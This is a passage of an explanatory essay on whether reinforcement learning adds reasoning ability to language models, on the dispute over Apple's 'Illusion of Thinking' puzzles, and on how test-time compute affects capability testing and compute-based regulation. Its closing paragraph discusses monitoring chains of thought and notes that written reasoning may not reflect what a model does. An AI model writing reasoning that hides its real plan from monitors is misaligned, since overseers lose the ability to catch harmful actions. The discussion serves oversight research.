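Power sampling came close to the trained model on mathematics and beat it on programming, but that model was trained only on MATH problems. Simply lowering the temperature produced 19 of the 25 points that the base model gained on MATH-500.

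Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the power distribution explains the gains. They found that with a realistic amount of computation, Karan and Du's sampler does not reach that distribution and mostly keeps whichever version the base model assigns a higher probability. A simple best-of-n method that periodically kept only the most probable partial answers reproduced most of the gains of a later power sampler. If they are right, power sampling is itself a form of best-of-n that uses the base model's probabilities as the verifier. That should work when the most probable answer tends to be right, which is less likely on hard problems.

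Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on hard problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling averaged 11.7%, compared with 15.0% for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 23.0% for the trained model. On all 120 problems, a variant of power sampling that rewrote only at selected points did no better than ordinary sampling. The sampler may partly explain these weak results, because 22% of its AIME responses ended without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling.

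To find the source of the trained model's advantage, Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side on the same growing text. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. All of these answers began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening. Making the base model start with that word, with no further help, recovered 35% of the gain.

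Training taught the model which word to write at which point, even if the base model could write everything in between. The 4% of tokens from the trained model comes to about 250 per answer, and each one changes what the base model writes next. These choices were also hard to imitate. Accuracy was 14.7% when the researchers used the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement, and 4.5% when they inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule.

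The mixture also did well at pass@256, scoring 67.5% against 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The trained model's choices therefore helped solve problems that it tended to miss when it wrote the whole answer, so its own pass@256 understates what it learned.

### The case that training extends a model's reach

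Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is close to zero, about 1.5 when p is 2%, and practically zero when p is one in eight. RLVR commonly makes eight attempts at each training problem, so a single success suggests that the problem's pass@256 is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 much further, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

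Chen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Standard GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, so they gave every wrong attempt a negative reward, which trained the model only on what to avoid.

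This shows that reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@256, but the gains beyond the base model were small. The full method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 changed by 0.4 points or less. Making wrong answers less likely shifts probability towards other answers the model might write, so it helps only if a correct solution is among them.

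Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that a 3-billion-parameter model became better during training at finishing solutions that it now rarely started. They used Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 with a varying target, because a program can list every valid solution. As training continued, the share of valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts rose to 34% and then fell to 11%. But when they supplied the first number and operation of a chosen solution, such as "4 ×", the trained model completed a solution from that start 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. With the same hint, an earlier version of the model did so 11.3% of the time.

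Training may also extend the range of problems a model can solve by making single steps more reliable. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and has about a three-in-four chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. At 70% per step, the probability of solving the problem is 16.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), using invented algebra systems so that models could not have memorised the answers. They trained several small models on single steps only and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. Some models also became worse at single steps that they had already mastered.

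Failing 128 times shows only that the success rate is probably below about 2%, so the base model may have been able to solve these problems, though rarely. But the number of samples it needs to match the trained model grows quickly with the number of steps. On a five-step problem, one attempt with a 70% chance of getting each step right produces as many correct answers on average as about 69 attempts with a 30% chance. On a ten-step problem, it matches about 4,800. On long enough problems, making rare correct answers common is in practice the same as adding an ability.

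The largest reported gains come from a curriculum. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed, showed it a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, and then applied GRPO. They did this three times for each of five models. Compared with the starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable.

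The gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because a stronger model wrote the worked solutions, and distillation was already known to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME in 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for the base version of that model over four years of the exam. Something in the set-up, such as a length limit or a strict answer format, may have lowered the starting models' scores, and training could have fixed that without teaching them any mathematics.

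Another experiment supports the opposite view. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 saved stages of RLVR on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They inserted mistakes into the model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every stage, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Another classifier could distinguish early stages from late ones using activity at the final answer, but hardly at all using activity during the reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes the distribution of outputs but not how the model internally handles arithmetic mistakes.

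The model had little to learn in this experiment, since its accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, or about three problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But the earliest version they tested had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the model knew before that training.

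### What pass@k can show

A language model gives almost every text some small probability, so with enough attempts it would write a solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Pass@k therefore shows how much the training reduces the number of attempts needed, but it can't show that a base model could never produce a solution.

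Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts is correct also gives credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's successful solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Their programming results are less likely to be inflated by lucky guesses, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

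A correct solution is of little use if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. The base model in the two-problem example solves B about five times in 256 attempts. A unit test or proof checker would find those five, but a majority vote would almost certainly miss them. For questions without a verifier, a model that is right on the first attempt is therefore more useful than the base model given any number of attempts, whether or not training added new ability.

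Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, trained briefly and mostly on mathematics. Yue and colleagues' own longest run used about 460,000 attempts and Chen and colleagues' about 1.2 million, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, which started from a far larger model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. None of these experiments compares a frontier reasoning model with its base model, so we don't yet know whether the findings hold for frontier models. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for o1 because OpenAI has not released its base model.

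## Where does more thinking time help, and where does it stop?

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough, and that the models think less as puzzles approach that size. The researchers used puzzles because they could change a puzzle's size without changing its rules, and because they worried that answers to well-known mathematics benchmarks had leaked into the models' training data.

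### The dispute over hard puzzles

One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need at least 31 and eight need at least 255. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involved swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move within 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the moves.

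"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its ordinary model V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models did better, even when the others could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. This is further evidence that one long chain of thought can do more than many short ones. On large puzzles, every model scored close to zero. The chains of thought grew with puzzle size at first, then became shorter near the point of failure, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help them solve larger versions.

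In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as support for his argument since 1998 that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and break down on others. He called it bad news for anyone hoping that inference-time compute would get language models back on track. His reading fits well with Apple's finding that Claude could make about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Marcus conceded that many people also fail the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, but said that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably.

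In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the test. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Apple counted those puzzles as failures. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, pointed out that Lawsen's paper contained mathematical errors and that Lawsen had acknowledged it was a joke.

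Including unsolvable puzzles was a mistake, but it can't explain why Claude failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs. The length limit doesn't explain much either. The moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi take only about 2,550 tokens, and with twelve disks Claude made its first wrong move before move 50. Many textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps.

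Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, suggested that small errors add up. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time. But if the error rate were constant, success would fall gradually as disks were added. A model that solved seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight about 64% of the time, whereas Marcus reads Apple's chart as showing Claude somewhat below 80% at seven disks and near zero at eight. So Claude probably made more errors per move with eight disks, or stopped working through the moves properly.

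Khan and colleagues also tested whether tools help on River Crossing. OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs when it had no tools, and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and found another. GPT-4o had the same tool but ran a wrong plan without detecting the error. These are single case studies, but they suggest that Apple's limit applied to models working in text alone, and that tools help most when a model uses them to test its own plan.

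### How success falls as problems grow

A later study of simpler tasks found a gradual decline instead of a collapse. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The tasks included adding n numbers and checking whether n brackets match, with n up to 500. The chance of a right answer roughly followed

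$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the smallest problems, p∞ is the level it approaches on very large ones, and ν measures how large a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If p₀ were 1 and p∞ were 0, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%.

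A constant risk of error at each step produces this kind of curve. In the addition task, the risk would be about 4% per number for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Writing more does not remove this risk unless the model also catches its mistakes. Doubling a model's size multiplied ν for addition by about 1.6, but larger models did not need noticeably fewer tokens for a correct answer.

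Length alone does not always make a problem difficult. Most of the sixteen open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) could follow a chain of 128 simple if-then steps. Frontier models can handle much longer problems, and more thinking extends their range. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on problems about which things are in front of or behind others. At medium and high reasoning effort, it was nearly perfect up to a problem size of 1,024. At 2,048, with high effort, it solved 94% of the problems in their original form but only 65% in an equivalent form. The larger test also presented the problems differently, so size may not be the only cause of the drop.

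Newer models may show a milder form of the drop in thinking effort that Apple saw. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens even on the deepest logic problems. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 wrote more as depth increased, without necessarily reasoning better. The paper treats the short reasoning chains as efficient, but accuracy fell with depth, so the models may also have stopped too soon.

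### What larger budgets add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models with tools and far more tokens than Apple allowed. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about 2 hours to 14.

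Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent uses roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

McFadyen and colleagues, whose comparison of deep and shallow attempts used some of the same models, also measured what larger budgets added beyond those that evaluators usually allow:

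| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it amounts to 1.4 more problems solved out of twelve, and it varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench shows the clearest limit, since using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

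### Does the model need to check its own work?

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its work, for instance by running code or testing an attack, and little when feedback is weak. The philosopher Toby Ord had predicted in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the gains would be largest on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions and on tasks that take people a long time.

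The HealthBench results support this explanation. McFadyen and colleagues normally scored each run by its best answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Producing more answers helps little if a model can't recognise its best one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models could run code, they kept their correct answers.

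Humanity's Last Exam only partly fits this pattern. The models had no tools and nothing to run, yet they gained 8.3 points from the larger budget even without feedback on whether an answer was right, and 15.5 points with it. Some of the gain without feedback probably comes from counting only the best answer. HealthBench may understate improvement because a small language model graded the answers and may have missed differences between good ones.

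Noam Brown's main counterexample, in his Latent Space interview, is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports. No program can check whether such a report is good, so Brown considers its success an existence proof that reasoning models can work in unverifiable domains. It does show that reinforcement learning on checkable problems can produce a model that is also useful for other problems. But we can't tell from a useful report how much its quality depends on thinking time. Some of the benefit of a longer run may come from reading more sources rather than more thinking.

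### Thinking for longer than in training

Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that a rising curve can mean two different things. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per problem might improve as its budget rises to 100,000 tokens and then stop, or it might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training length "compute extrapolation." He measures it from a length N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks no longer than N, which keeps a few unusually long training attempts from distorting the result. If performance keeps rising until 20 times N, the model has an extrapolation ceiling of 20.

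If improvement stops at the training length, developers must train a model on longer chains before it can benefit from them. Test-time compute then mostly lets a model use what its training prepared it for. If improvement continues past that length, users can pay for more computation and get performance that the model never reached in training. This would be much stronger support for Brown's claim that test-time compute is a new dimension of scaling.

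Tillman believes that o1 and R1 stopped improving near the lengths they were trained on, and that companies began to extend the gains past those lengths only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Experiments on early models support the first claim. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) told a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs to continue after it had finished. Its score on the 2024 AIME stayed at 77.8% after one or two rounds, and it almost never changed its answer. Wu also found that even ordinary models score higher as the length limit rises if the limits are below the length they normally write, but this shows only that cutting a model off lowers its score.

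AISI's runs of 50 million tokens may well be longer than the runs the models were trained on. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know how much compute the companies used per task in training.

Training models on longer chains would also take a lot of compute if Ord's estimate from October 2025 is right. He compared the two charts OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, 100 times more thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain is about half as large, he estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. For smaller gains, ten times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy about as much as three times more thinking.

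At first, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was still worthwhile, because reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the total training compute. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run take 5.5 times as much compute. Ord's figures come from a few charts of OpenAI models, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 charts. More efficient training methods could also change the ratio. But if it is even roughly right, a model that can extrapolate saves its developer a lot of training.

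### Consequences for safety testing and regulation

A model that fails a test for dangerous abilities with 2.5 million tokens might pass it with 50 million. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown therefore argues against reporting a single score. He proposes plotting performance against compute and updating companies' preparedness frameworks (their rules for assessing dangerous capabilities) to account for realistic heavy use. AISI already tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. The budget also affects measurements of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in cybersecurity task length is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

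High costs may keep some dangerous uses out of reach, but probably not for long. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the data gave estimates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. An evaluator who tests only at today's affordable budgets could miss capabilities that many users will be able to afford a year later.

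Rules based on training compute face a different problem. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify the models that need closer regulation. In his Forethought essay, Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing models, counting in powers of ten:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{pretraining compute}+0.7\times\text{increase in inference compute}$$

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below the EU threshold, but with 10,000 times more inference compute it would, by the formula, have the abilities of a model trained with about 10²⁷. Regulators could try to count inference compute too, but the same model would then fall under different rules depending on how someone used it. Ord acknowledged that many methods stop improving long before a 10,000-fold increase, but expected companies to keep raising that limit.

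Ruiloba Portilla thinks regulatory thresholds based on training compute can still work. His analysis of published benchmark scores found that gains from inference levelled off in every period, and that models with more training compute did better with the same amount of inference. He estimated that making up for 10 times less training compute takes about 25 times more inference. The token counts in his main example, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14, so it may take less inference than he reports. He also found that the number of tokens models could use before their gains levelled off had generally grown over time. Most of his benchmarks are short-answer questions, while AISI saw cybersecurity scores still rising at 50 million tokens. Training thresholds may therefore work less well for the long tasks that worry regulators most. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis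 on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty based on such thresholds.

Long chains of thought might also make models easier to supervise. Some alignment researchers hope that a person or a monitoring program could read a model's reasoning and spot a harmful plan before the model acts on it. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier studies that found discrepancies between models' written thoughts and their final answers, and the maze experiments from Kambhampati's lab give a similar reason for caution. Length is also an obstacle. Nobody could routinely read runs of 50 million tokens, even though much of that total is text the model rereads, so other models would have to do most of the monitoring.
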